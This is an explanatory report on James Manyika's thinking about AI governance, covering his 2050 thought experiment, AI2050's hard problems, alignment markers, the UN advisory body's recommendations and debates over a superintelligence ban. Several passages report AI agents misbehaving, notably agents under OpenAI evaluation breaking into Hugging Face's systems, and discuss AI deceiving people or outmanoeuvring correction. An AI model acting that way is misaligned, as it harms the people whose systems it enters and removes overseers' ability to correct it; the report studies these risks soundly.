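# James Manyika on AI governance, risk and benefits

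## Manyika's career and his test for getting AI right

James Manyika is Google's senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society, and writes and speaks widely on how to develop and govern artificial intelligence (AI). In *Getting AI Right*, Manyika (2022) dates his serious interest in the field to 1989, when, as an undergraduate at the University of Zimbabwe, he took on a project to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the links between many simple units. He went on to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and took a doctorate in AI and robotics, according to *James Manyika*, a profile on the website of AI2050, a research programme he co-chairs. He spent twenty-six years at the consultancy McKinsey & Company, where he led the McKinsey Global Institute's research on technology and the economy, and moved to Google early in 2022. He has also served as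 vice chair of the US National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress set up to advise the president, and as co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

### The Daedalus issue of 2022

Manyika's fullest early statement on AI appeared within months of his move to Google, in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He edited the issue, called "AI & Society", which was the journal's first on AI since 1988. In the 1988 issue, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had asked why the editors did not wait until AI achieved something. Manyika (2026), introducing a later *Daedalus* issue on science, described the field in 1988 as caught between disappointment and rebirth. By 2022 programs had beaten the best human players at Go, predicted the shapes of proteins and begun to write fluent text.

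He commissioned twenty-five essays and arranged them in ten sections, half on the technology and half on its place in society. Some contributors were AI builders, including Jeffrey Dean of Google and Mira Murati, then at OpenAI. Others criticized the builders. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal, for example, argued that people who have no voice in an AI system come to distrust it for the same reasons they distrust a political system that gives them no voice.

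Manyika's introduction follows three questions through the essays: where AI's development stands, what opportunities and challenges AI brings for society, and how much about AI is really about us. On the first question, he distinguished the shortcomings of systems already in use from limits on what AI can do at all, a distinction his later lists keep. The shortcomings include biased or false outputs and decisions that nobody can explain. The limits he named were in causal reasoning and learning from a single example. Manyika wanted to fix the shortcomings, which makes AI safer, and to lift the limits, which makes it more powerful.

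Overcoming the limits might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which, unlike AI built for one task, would be at least as capable as humans on almost any problem. He thought DeepMind and OpenAI, the best-known organisations pursuing AGI, were still a long way from it. But he saw growing agreement among leading researchers that people should start preparing, including for the chance that several kinds of AGI could emerge.

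His survey of the social questions covers jobs, bias, surveillance and war. In it, he says that competition between companies or countries may hinder safety measures that work only if rivals adopt them together. The question about "us" led him to ask what people should compare AI with. They can measure a system against the best human at a task, an average practitioner, or the whole range of human abilities. He gave most weight to comparing AI with what people choose to use it for and what they need from it, because he regards its effects on society as a matter of choice.

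### A conditional yes

Near the end Manyika asks whether all this is worth it. If it is not, he says, the logical response might be to stop developing and deploying AI. He spends one sentence on that option, saying it "hardly seems realistic" given the economic and strategic stakes, the competition already under way, AI's usefulness and its potential benefits. His own answer is "a conditional yes". In an interview for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2022 Bulletin*, he repeated that his yes depended on getting a long list of things right.

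Manyika uses a thought experiment to work out what belongs on the list. It came from a conference panel where the host, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, put a version of it to the speakers. Manyika admits that he has forgotten both Russell's wording and his own reply. In his version, it is 2050, AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and people generally acknowledge this. He then reasons backwards to the opportunities that must have been taken, the hard problems that must have been solved and the misuses that must have been avoided. This method gives conditions for a good outcome but not its probability, which Manyika does not estimate.

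Reasoning backwards, he arrived at four groups of challenges. The first is to build AI that is powerful enough to deliver the hoped-for benefits and safe enough to earn public trust. The second is to apply it to what matters most, such as health, climate and science, and to make sure everyone benefits, since without deliberate effort the gains could go to the few people, firms and countries in the lead. The third is to develop, use and govern it responsibly despite the race between companies and between countries. The fourth is to adapt institutions, and people's idea of what it is to be human, to increasingly capable machines.

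Manyika closes by complaining that most of the world's ingenuity, effort and money goes to commercial applications and AI's economic potential, and too little to the other conditions. "We can change that," he adds. He had just joined one of the largest commercial developers of AI, so the complaint carries some weight as an admission, but it is a little unclear whom he means by "we".

### From four groups to five hard problems

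The four groups became a research agenda at AI2050, a fellowship programme that Manyika co-chairs with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, at the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, last updated in June 2023, sets out the problems that AI2050 and its fellows work on. It has ten items under four headings that match the groups of 2022. Manyika phrases the items in the past tense, as if looking back from 2050 ("Solved the economic challenges and opportunities..."). He counts a problem as solved if people have made dramatic advances on it, or if they "stay significantly ahead" of the difficulties as AI improves and as people use and misuse it.

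In September 2024 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched *The Digitalist Papers*, a volume of essays on AI and democracy. Manyika's essay, "Getting AI Right: A 2050 Thought Experiment", concludes the volume with what Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* describes as "an ambitious agenda". In it he cuts the ten items to five hard problems. He describes each problem, says what people must do about it and proposes markers of progress, which are signs of whether the work is succeeding. The technology executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024) lists 31 markers in his blog summary of the essay. The table gives one marker for each problem, and its last column matches the five problems to the ten items by their wording.

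| Hard problem (2024) | What people must do | One marker of progress | Items of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable, safer and trustworthy AI | Build systems fit for ambitious uses, fix the flaws of current ones, earn public trust | Training and running AI takes orders of magnitude fewer resources | 1, 2 |
| AI for humanity's greatest challenges | Direct AI towards people's needs, prosperity, science and social problems | AI assists workers more than it displaces them | 4, 5, 6 |
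| Responsible development, use and governance | Keep humans involved and get countries and companies to cooperate | Countries everywhere adopt harmonised AI standards | 7, 8 |
| Co-evolution of society, and what it means to be human | Adapt education, government and social contracts; rethink work and purpose | A celebrated genre of AI-enabled art has museum-like institutions | 9, 10 |
| Alignment with increasingly powerful AI | Keep AI compatible with humans as its abilities pass theirs | Practical methods exist for understanding communities of agents | 3 |

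Some markers are much easier to check than others. Anyone can measure a fall in resource use or see whether the museums exist. But another marker is "greater robustness", which almost any improvement would satisfy.

Alignment was the third of ten items on the 2023 list, under the heading of capabilities, but by 2024 it had become a separate problem. The eighth item in 2023 mentioned development races "at the expense of safety" and included a call for "verifiable AI treaties". Neither phrase has a counterpart among the 2024 markers that Wladawsky-Berger lists, although several include more general calls for international agreement.

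### Alignment as a worked example

Alignment means making AI systems act in keeping with human goals, preferences or values. In 2022 Manyika called it "a looming question" and mostly reported other people's disagreements about it. Some researchers thought the fear of losing control was overblown, while others thought the danger was distant but wanted research to begin. He described Russell's proposal, in which a machine stays uncertain about what people want and infers it from their behavior, and then two problems it doesn't solve. The first is that human preferences are malleable, so what the machine is supposed to learn can change. The second, which the philosopher John Tasioulas argued in the same issue, is that following human preferences doesn't settle what those preferences ought to be.

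By 2024 Manyika was asking for specific things. In Wladawsky-Berger's summary, his six markers for alignment are:

- robust technical methods for aligning individual AI systems with individual or collective preferences
- international and societal agreements to base alignment on universal norms
- practical methods, and continuing research, for understanding how communities of intelligent agents interact
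- testing for likely capabilities before AI systems acquire them
- mechanisms for coping with uncontrolled gains, corruption, deception and manipulation by capable systems
- robust monitoring, incident reporting and response, with protocols agreed beforehand for the emergence of superintelligent capabilities

By 2026 the marker on communities of agents, which might have seemed a specialist's concern in 2024, had become central to Manyika's thinking about AGI. On 16 September 2026 Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes as a forum for their own and outside researchers. Manyika introduced it with Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, and their introduction starts from the premise that AGI is near. According to a disclaimer on the institute's site, its essays reflect their authors'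 ideas and not Google's official view.

Eight days later Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, proposed that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any single model. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task on its own, often with tools and help from other systems. Manyika had already worked with Agüera y Arcas on rethinking intelligence, as in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*. The governance adviser Mark Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, picks out two claims from the new essay. The first is that an apparently single agent is really "a multitude" of models, with their tools and stored memories, which regroup as the context changes. The second is that a network's intelligence lies in the rules, procedures and feedback that connect its members, so a well-organised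 group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

Six months earlier, Manyika's two co-authors had explained what this means for alignment in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which he did not co-write. The paper starts from experiments on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. As they do so, these models conduct something like a debate among different perspectives. The researchers deliberately primed and amplified this debate, and they conclude that it explains why the models are more accurate on hard tasks. The paper also argues that earlier leaps in intelligence, from primate groups to language and writing, came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains, and the authors expect the next leap to follow this pattern.

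The usual way of aligning AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and networks of agents would need similar roles and norms. Some AI systems would check others. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

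Neely accepts that anyone can fill a role if only the quality of the work matters, but not when someone must be accountable for it. A board cannot inspect an assembly that keeps re-forming, so a named person has to own the whole system. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, also sees a gap between owners, because a few platforms may govern their own agents tightly while nobody has the authority to settle disputes across platforms. This report adds its own objection to the courtroom comparison. Courts depend on judges who fear disgrace and witnesses who fear prison, and Evans and colleagues do not say what would replace those fears for an agent that can copy itself at will.

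By late 2026, the research half of Manyika's marker on communities of agents looks met. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May, updates an earlier set of priorities partly because of the spread of autonomous agents. The need is also widely felt, and Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that making models well-behaved one at a time is not enough. Practical methods are less advanced. People are watching communities of agents closely but cannot yet predict or steer them reliably. In the AI Village, a project that Kozobarich (2026) followed for *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, 27 agents work for eight hours a day on shared goals such as running merchandise stores. Kozobarich calls it closer to a field site than a controlled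 experiment. Evans and colleagues concede that almost none of a century's research on how human teams perform has yet been applied to AI reasoning.

The marker on monitoring and response is further from being met. Some incidents are reported, and by October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. But the Singapore Consensus also records that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users. Its stated purpose is to help safety research keep pace with capabilities, which is less ambitious than Manyika's goal for AI2050 of staying significantly ahead.

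As for response, Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. The response was fast, but it followed an order to one company rather than a protocol that the parties had agreed beforehand. According to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (2026), the DeepMind Institute's first essays suggest independent tests and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced models. This remains a proposal, and no international protocol for superintelligence was in force by December 2026.

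### The case for a halt

In 2022, before ChatGPT, Manyika dismissed the idea of a halt. Few people were asking for one then, but many have since. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including scientists and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

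The argument for such a ban is that developers are on course to build superintelligence while understanding little about how their systems work and having no dependable way to steer them. If such a system pursued goals at odds with human ones, it could outmanoeuvre people's efforts to correct it, and they might get no second attempt. AI's benefits would still be worth having after a delay of decades, but extinction is permanent, so even a one-in-ten chance of it would be reason enough to wait. AI could also be dangerous without having bad goals. Rapid automation could destabilise economies, and a country that expects a rival's AI to undermine its deterrent might be tempted to strike first.

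Advocates have also considered feasibility. They propose a staged international agreement under which governments would locate and monitor the specialised chips AI depends on.

Manyika answers this only in part. He rejected a halt to all development and use of AI. A ban on superintelligence would leave most present uses alone, and neither his 2022 introduction nor Wladawsky-Berger's account of the 2024 essay contains a reply to that narrower proposal. His point about competition is a strong objection to a halt by one company or country, since the others would carry on, but a weaker one to a treaty, whose purpose is to bind rivals together. His 2023 list also includes verifiable treaties among the problems to be solved, so he presumably doesn't think they are impossible.

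The order to Anthropic provides a little evidence of what is realistic, because a government got two commercially valuable models switched off within hours despite the stakes Manyika cites. But the order concerned access, not development, and it bound only one company under one government. It provides almost no evidence on whether the United States and China could verify each other's restraint.

His co-authors Evans and colleagues reply differently, saying that picturing AI as one supreme mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". An editorial objection is that a society of agents still runs on large models and many chips, so limits on either would affect it too, and that people can lose control of many agents as well as of one. A better reply for Manyika would be that delay also does harm. If AI brings the medical advances he expects, delaying it means they arrive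 too late for the people who die waiting. The strength of this reply depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, which the 2050 thought experiment was not designed to estimate.

Manyika's yes and the signatories' no both depend on people solving the hard problems, but the signatories want them solved first. The two camps disagree about what developers may do in the meantime and about who has to prove the case.

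### When two goals conflict

A list of conditions gives clear guidance as long as people can meet all of them at once. The objections that follow are again editorial, based on the wording of the lists. Suppose a company must decide whether to release a powerful model for anyone to download and modify. Release would help researchers and entrepreneurs in countries that do not lead in AI, which Manyika wants under his second hard problem. It would also help people who want to remove the safeguards, which he wants to prevent under his third. His marker for this case is widely adopted mechanisms that encourage openness while limiting what bad actors gain from it. But the company has to decide before those mechanisms are in place, and Manyika doesn't rank the five problems or set thresholds that would help it choose.

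A less obvious conflict concerns the resources needed to train AI. Manyika would count it as progress if training took orders of magnitude fewer resources, and for universities and poorer countries it plainly would be. But it would also let more people train dangerous models and make those people harder to monitor. It would therefore help solve his first problem but make his third and fifth harder to solve.

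In his defence, Manyika never presented the list as a rule for decisions. He says the 2024 version may be "idiosyncratic" and invites others to argue towards shared lists of what matters most. Others are making their own lists, and the Noema piece draws on a 23-member coalition from different regions and political perspectives. A research funder such as AI2050 can do without a ranking because it can back work on all ten items at once, but a company about to release a model needs one. Even Manyika's complaint that commercial effort is disproportionate depends on some idea of the right proportion, which he does not give.

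The question also has a weakness. It imagines a 2050 in which people generally acknowledge that AI has been beneficial, but Manyika had noted in 2022 that human preferences are malleable. An AI that changed what people want, or what they believe about AI, could lead them to call it beneficial even if it had not been.

AI2050's definition of "solve" is the closest any of these texts comes to a threshold. On a strict reading, staying significantly ahead of the challenges would mean that developers hold back more capable systems whenever alignment research falls behind, which comes close to what advocates of a halt demand. The definition could also be read loosely, as an aspiration for researchers that binds nobody. Manyika has not specified any consequence for falling behind.

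## The UN advisory body and what became of its proposals

Manyika counts cooperation between countries and companies among his hard problems, and he had a chance to work on it directly from October 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Manyika co-chaired it with Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. Guterres chose the members from governments' nominations and a public call for candidates. The 38 members and their secretary came from 33 countries, about half of them in the Global South. The members included ministers, academics, civil society advocates and company executives, all serving in a personal capacity.

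The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had a year to do its work, according to the terms of reference in its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It had to write a first report by the end of 2023 and a second by August 2024. The second could discuss the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency. The body also had to respect the prerogatives of nations, regions and industry.

The interim report came out on 21 December 2023, after what Manyika said were 400 meetings in just over two months, most of them among the members' own working groups. At Davos in January 2024, he told reporters that the members had first agreed on what global governance had to do and left the choice of institutions for later (United Nations, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*). Marietje Schaake of Stanford recalled that some members wanted to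 "put a marker down now", but she thought it too ambitious to announce after six weeks that they knew how to govern AI globally.

In 2024 the advisory body held 18 "deep dives" on single subjects with more than 500 experts, received more than 250 written submissions, and met governments and others at more than 40 events. The Secretary-General's technology office also surveyed 348 experts for the body about AI's risks. Of these, 175 were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which has 29 of the UN's 193 member states, so the survey's respondents were less globally representative than the body's members.

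The final report appeared in September 2024 as a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. It shows what Manyika was willing to put forward as co-chair, but it is weaker evidence of his own view on any particular point. Two articles he co-wrote are better guides to his views. One, with Artigas, Schaake and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, presented the interim report, and the other, with Artigas alone, presented the final one.

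### Three gaps

The members found a "global governance deficit" and divided it into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To measure representation, they checked which countries had joined seven non-UN AI initiatives, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries and none from the Western group. Artigas and Manyika gave both totals near the start of their article in The Strategist, *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*.

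The figure of seven could not have been higher, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which only seven countries could have joined. The figure of 118 fairly reflects how many countries are excluded from the richer countries' groups, though the sample leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions.

Without coordination, separate initiatives could split the world into incompatible sets of rules. Many UN agencies deal with AI, but none covers all of it. Governments and companies make commitments, but compliance is often voluntary and they may do little to implement them.

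### Seven recommendations

| Recommendation (2024) | Purpose | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks; extra reports on new dangers | 40 members since February 2026; preliminary report in July, first brief in September |
| Policy dialogue | Twice-yearly exchange on governance, including voluntary reports of serious incidents | First met in July 2026; next meeting due May 2027 |
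| Standards exchange | Common register of definitions and standards | Outside the General Assembly's 2025 resolution |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres offering training, computing power and data | Outside the resolution; Guterres promised proposals on capacity in July 2026 |
| Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries that lack the means to use AI | As for the network |
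| Data framework | Shared rules on the origin and use of training data | Outside the resolution |
| AI office | Small unit under the Secretary-General to support the other six | Several UN offices share the work |

Days after the report came out, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to both the panel and the dialogue. Manyika and Artigas also signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a nonbinding ten-point statement by 21 researchers and policy specialists. Its sponsors were Alondra Nelson, another member of the advisory body, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* lists transparent research, risk assessment of AI models and wider scientific cooperation among the declaration's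 requests.

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by consensus in a single resolution on 26 August 2025. But the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, warned that its flexibility in the negotiations did not mean giving up on "robust capacity-building", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Guterres then proposed 40 experts for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa became co-chairs.

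The panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Its main worry is that policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act on it by the time it is clear. Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, and expects policymakers to repeat the omission.

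The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres gave it four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share experience, so it produces no rules. According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the second meeting will be in New York in May 2027, a longer gap than the advisory body wanted.

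The resolution covered none of the other five proposals, though UN agencies and standards bodies were already active in all these areas. If anything, there were too many standards. The main international bodies had 3 AI standards in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, with no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The exchange was meant to sort this out, and Manyika's 2024 marker, harmonised standards everywhere, depends on somebody doing so. The data framework was to offer model contracts and common rules on where training data come from, without creating new legal rights.

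The capacity network and the fund were the main offers to poorer countries. At the time, none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. The members wanted to put "a floor under the AI divide" by providing shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, for example to teach farmers in their own language, and data sets that no company has a commercial reason to build. They did not promise access to the most advanced machines, which even rich countries struggle to get. Governments and companies would contribute, and the members hoped the first projects could have money within six months. Almost two years later, Guterres was still telling governments that he would "soon" set out proposals on capacity (United Nations, 2026).

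The seventh proposal, the AI office, has no exact counterpart. A joint secretariat that includes Guterres's executive office supports the dialogue, according to a United Nations (2026) notice. The closest thing to a central unit is the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which also handles the Digital Compact and digital public infrastructure.

### Missed use

Manyika still brings up one of the body's ideas, missed use, which is the harm of failing to use AI where it would help. In Platformer's 2026 interview *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, he recalled that the members' first list of risks contained predictable ones, such as misapplication and misuse. Many members, especially those from the Global South, then insisted on adding missed use, arguing that in some places going without AI is riskier than using it. Manyika gives the example of a place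 with hardly any specialist doctors. When someone tells him that AI is not good enough, he asks "compared to what?", because a patient near Stanford's hospital has access to some of the world's best oncologists, while a patient elsewhere may have no oncologist.

Manyika said that the idea of missed use "got written into the recommendations". That slightly overstates the case, because the phrase appears in the members' account of the problem but in none of the seven recommendations, though the network and the fund are clearly remedies for it. The members blamed missed use on lack of trust, lack of capacity and ineffective governance.

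A flawed tool can be better than none, and regulators who count only the harms of use will miss this. But comparing a tool with nothing assumes that the tool works where people need it. The members warned that systems designed without local knowledge often work on a computer and then disappoint in practice. A bad diagnosis can also be worse than none if it sends a patient to the wrong treatment. The comparison also suits a company that sells AI, although, according to Manyika, the idea did not come from the companies.

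### An agency with powers

From the beginning, people had pressed for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Their argument is strong, and much of it follows from the advisory body's own text. Competitors who would not hold back alone might do so together, but only if inspectors could check that each side was keeping its promises. The members drew a similar lesson from nuclear history, writing that good norms are necessary but not sufficient. They also warned that AI is so fast and opaque that it may be too late to respond once a threat appears. Such regimes also take a long time to build. The members gave the example of chemical weapons, where it took from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the treaty of 1993.

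They still declined to recommend an agency. They wrote that the consultations had shown that the case for one with enforcement powers "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They also doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons, which are expensive, hard to hide and dependent on particular materials, many of which states control. Weapons that use AI can be cheap and easy to hide, and companies as well as states hold the most powerful systems. That September, Artigas said existing frameworks were enough for the group's goals, according to GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*.

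Manyika's public position seems to have softened during the consultations. *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, which he signed with Bremmer, Artigas and others in December 2023, called for the international community to be able to "police itself", with accountability and "even enforcement action". The September 2024 article calls for "adaptable guardrails" and does not mention enforcement. Governments' reluctance may explain the change, or his earlier co-authors may have cared more about the earlier wording than he did.

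The members did not rule out an agency. They outlined what one might do, including verifying compliance and investigating incidents, and suggested thresholds for starting work on it: the prospect of uncontrollable AI, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence.

The prospect of uncontrollable AI is much less remote than it was in 2024. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to Bengio, a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe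 loss of control, but it concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can control more capable ones. The advisory body left governments to judge whether the threshold has been crossed, and set no date or procedure for doing so.

### The American objection

The US government thinks even the panel goes too far. When the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on 12 February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic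 competition.

The objection deserves more weight than it got in the vote. A country that leads in a decisive technology has good reason not to give a say over it to states that build none of it, or to rivals that want to slow it down. Each country has one vote in the Assembly, whatever its population or stake in AI, and American voters cannot remove UN officials who get things wrong. A panel that now only assesses evidence may later supply the grounds for binding rules, which is roughly what happened with climate science.

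Neither the panel nor the dialogue can regulate anything. Guterres had said at Davos that the UN was not asking to lead a global system, and that it had "no power and no money". He called this an advantage because it left the UN with no interests of its own to protect. Spain's delegate, speaking also for Costa Rica, answered the point about sovereignty by saying that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern alone. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel. Seventy-two UN members did not vote.

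The advisory body's members had kept their proposals limited partly because they doubted that governments would accept more, but in the vote the country with the leading AI companies rejected even these proposals. The members were probably right that an agency with inspectors had little chance, but they were too hopeful if they thought every government would accept a modest design.

### Company executives as rule-makers

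Another complaint is about who wrote the proposals. Manyika co-chaired the body while he was a senior executive at Google, and its members included Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, and Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer. An agency with inspectors would have inspected companies like theirs. The body's terms of reference protected industry's prerogatives, and it recommended no inspectors. Members sat in a personal capacity, but that does not suspend anyone's salary or shareholding, and the final report lists members without their employers. This matters even if everyone acted in good faith, because people are easily persuaded by arguments that suit their employer.

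Bremmer, one of the body's two rapporteurs, had defended a role for companies in *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay he wrote with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. They conceded that technology companies lack democratic legitimacy but argued that governance would have no chance of succeeding without them. The argument has some merit, since the companies know most about the systems and would have to carry out the rules. But it better supports hearing executives as witnesses than making one of them co-chair.

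At Davos, Manyika answered that Guterres's only instruction had been to be independent, ambitious and bold, and that members argued from expertise rather than politics. This addresses pressure from governments more than commercial interest. In a conversation about jobs, Platformer's interviewer asked how he distinguishes the economist in his head from the Google executive. He said he hears both, but that the other voice is more the AI researcher than the executive, a candid reply that offers no safeguard against commercial influence.

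Some of the evidence favours Manyika. The members wrote that nothing can justify concentrating decisions in the AI industry, and he told reporters that companies' voluntary commitments were "not enough". Governments' reluctance would also explain the absence of an agency on its own, without any influence from executives. But companies can make statements of principle without giving up much. Minutes showing who argued for what about the agency would be better evidence than anyone's assurances.

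The scientific panel has raised the same worry. Ukraine abstained in February because Russia's nominee helped manage a state-owned bank, and Britain asked the panel to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

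### Whether coordination can restrain competitors

The advisory body bet that coordination without enforcement could be useful for now. Advocates of an agency think such coordination cannot restrain states and companies that are racing each other, and the case for the seven recommendations depends on whether they are right.

The members' best evidence comes from finance and aviation. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another, and failing a review hurts a country's reputation. In civil aviation, industry and government experts write safety standards together, and states can close their markets to those who ignore them. Both arrangements work without a world police force, but they penalize those who ignore the rules. The UN's panel and dialogue have no comparable penalty yet, although a few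 large markets could supply one by admitting only AI systems that meet agreed standards.

The Hugging Face incident suggests the opposite. According to the panel, the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. More shared knowledge might not have helped, because the knowledge already existed and nobody was required to apply it. But one incident and one two-day dialogue are limited evidence, and it is too early to say whether the UN's arrangements have failed.

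Politicians are meanwhile asking for more. At the dialogue in July, Guterres appealed for far-reaching worldwide controls, according to Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). He is stepping down, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical to what the UN does next. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a smaller group that includes the United States and China, which may make agreement easier, but none of the 118 countries that the advisory body counted as left out is a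 member in its own right.

In the spring of 2026, before the panel had published its first findings or the dialogue had met, Platformer asked Manyika whether the world had made progress since 2023 or was moving backwards. His answer began, "We haven't made much progress." He said the great majority of countries had agreed on the basics: respect for human rights and international law, attention to both harms and possibilities, and a chance for everyone to take part in developing and using AI. Putting this into practice, he said, was "taking much longer".

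## His statements on risk and regulation, and Google's conduct

Under the UN's arrangements, companies and national governments decide how carefully AI is developed. Manyika helps make those decisions at Google and often explains them in public. In December 2022, near the end of his first year there, he described his job as "not so much to monitor" as to help teams build useful technology responsibly, according to Fortune (2022). In April 2023, Hassabis took charge of Google's core AI research, and Manyika took over the rest of the research division and the company's work on AI responsibility.

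### Warnings without numbers

In May 2023 Manyika and hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement gave no estimate of how likely extinction is, so people who put the chance at 1% could sign it along with people who put it at 50%.

The May statement went well beyond what Manyika had signed for Google that January. In the company's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, he and four colleagues, including Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed nine kinds of risk, such as bias, misinformation, weaker cybersecurity, releasing systems too early and harm to labour markets, but not loss of human control. Manyika had discussed that risk in his 2022 *Daedalus* introduction, so he probably hadn't changed his mind when he signed the May statement.

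Later in 2023 he told De Vynck of the Washington Post that AI was "an amazing, powerful, transformational technology", but acknowledged that "bad things could happen". His most concrete example came from his childhood in Rhodesia, where a white minority government repressed the black majority. "Think of what they could have done with that," he said of facial recognition. His fear in this example is that governments will misuse AI that works as intended, rather than that AI will escape control.

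He was more emphatic in a Bloomberg interview in autumn 2026. *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Manyika said "the dangers have always been real" and that people must take any risk of an existential crisis seriously. His main principle was that capability development "should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities". He said the industry's real race is "to get it right".

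Manyika doesn't give a probability, a timeline or a condition for stopping in any of these statements, as reported. He has a fair excuse for leaving out the probability, since nobody can reliably calculate one. But a stopping condition doesn't require a probability. An engineer can say that a bridge must close above a certain wind speed without knowing how often the wind will reach it. Manyika's principle has the form of such a rule, but he hasn't said how anyone would measure whether capability has outrun risk management, or what a company should do if it has.

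Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more definite that September. He said the industry needed to slow down, and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). People will have a good idea by the autumn of 2027 whether he was right.

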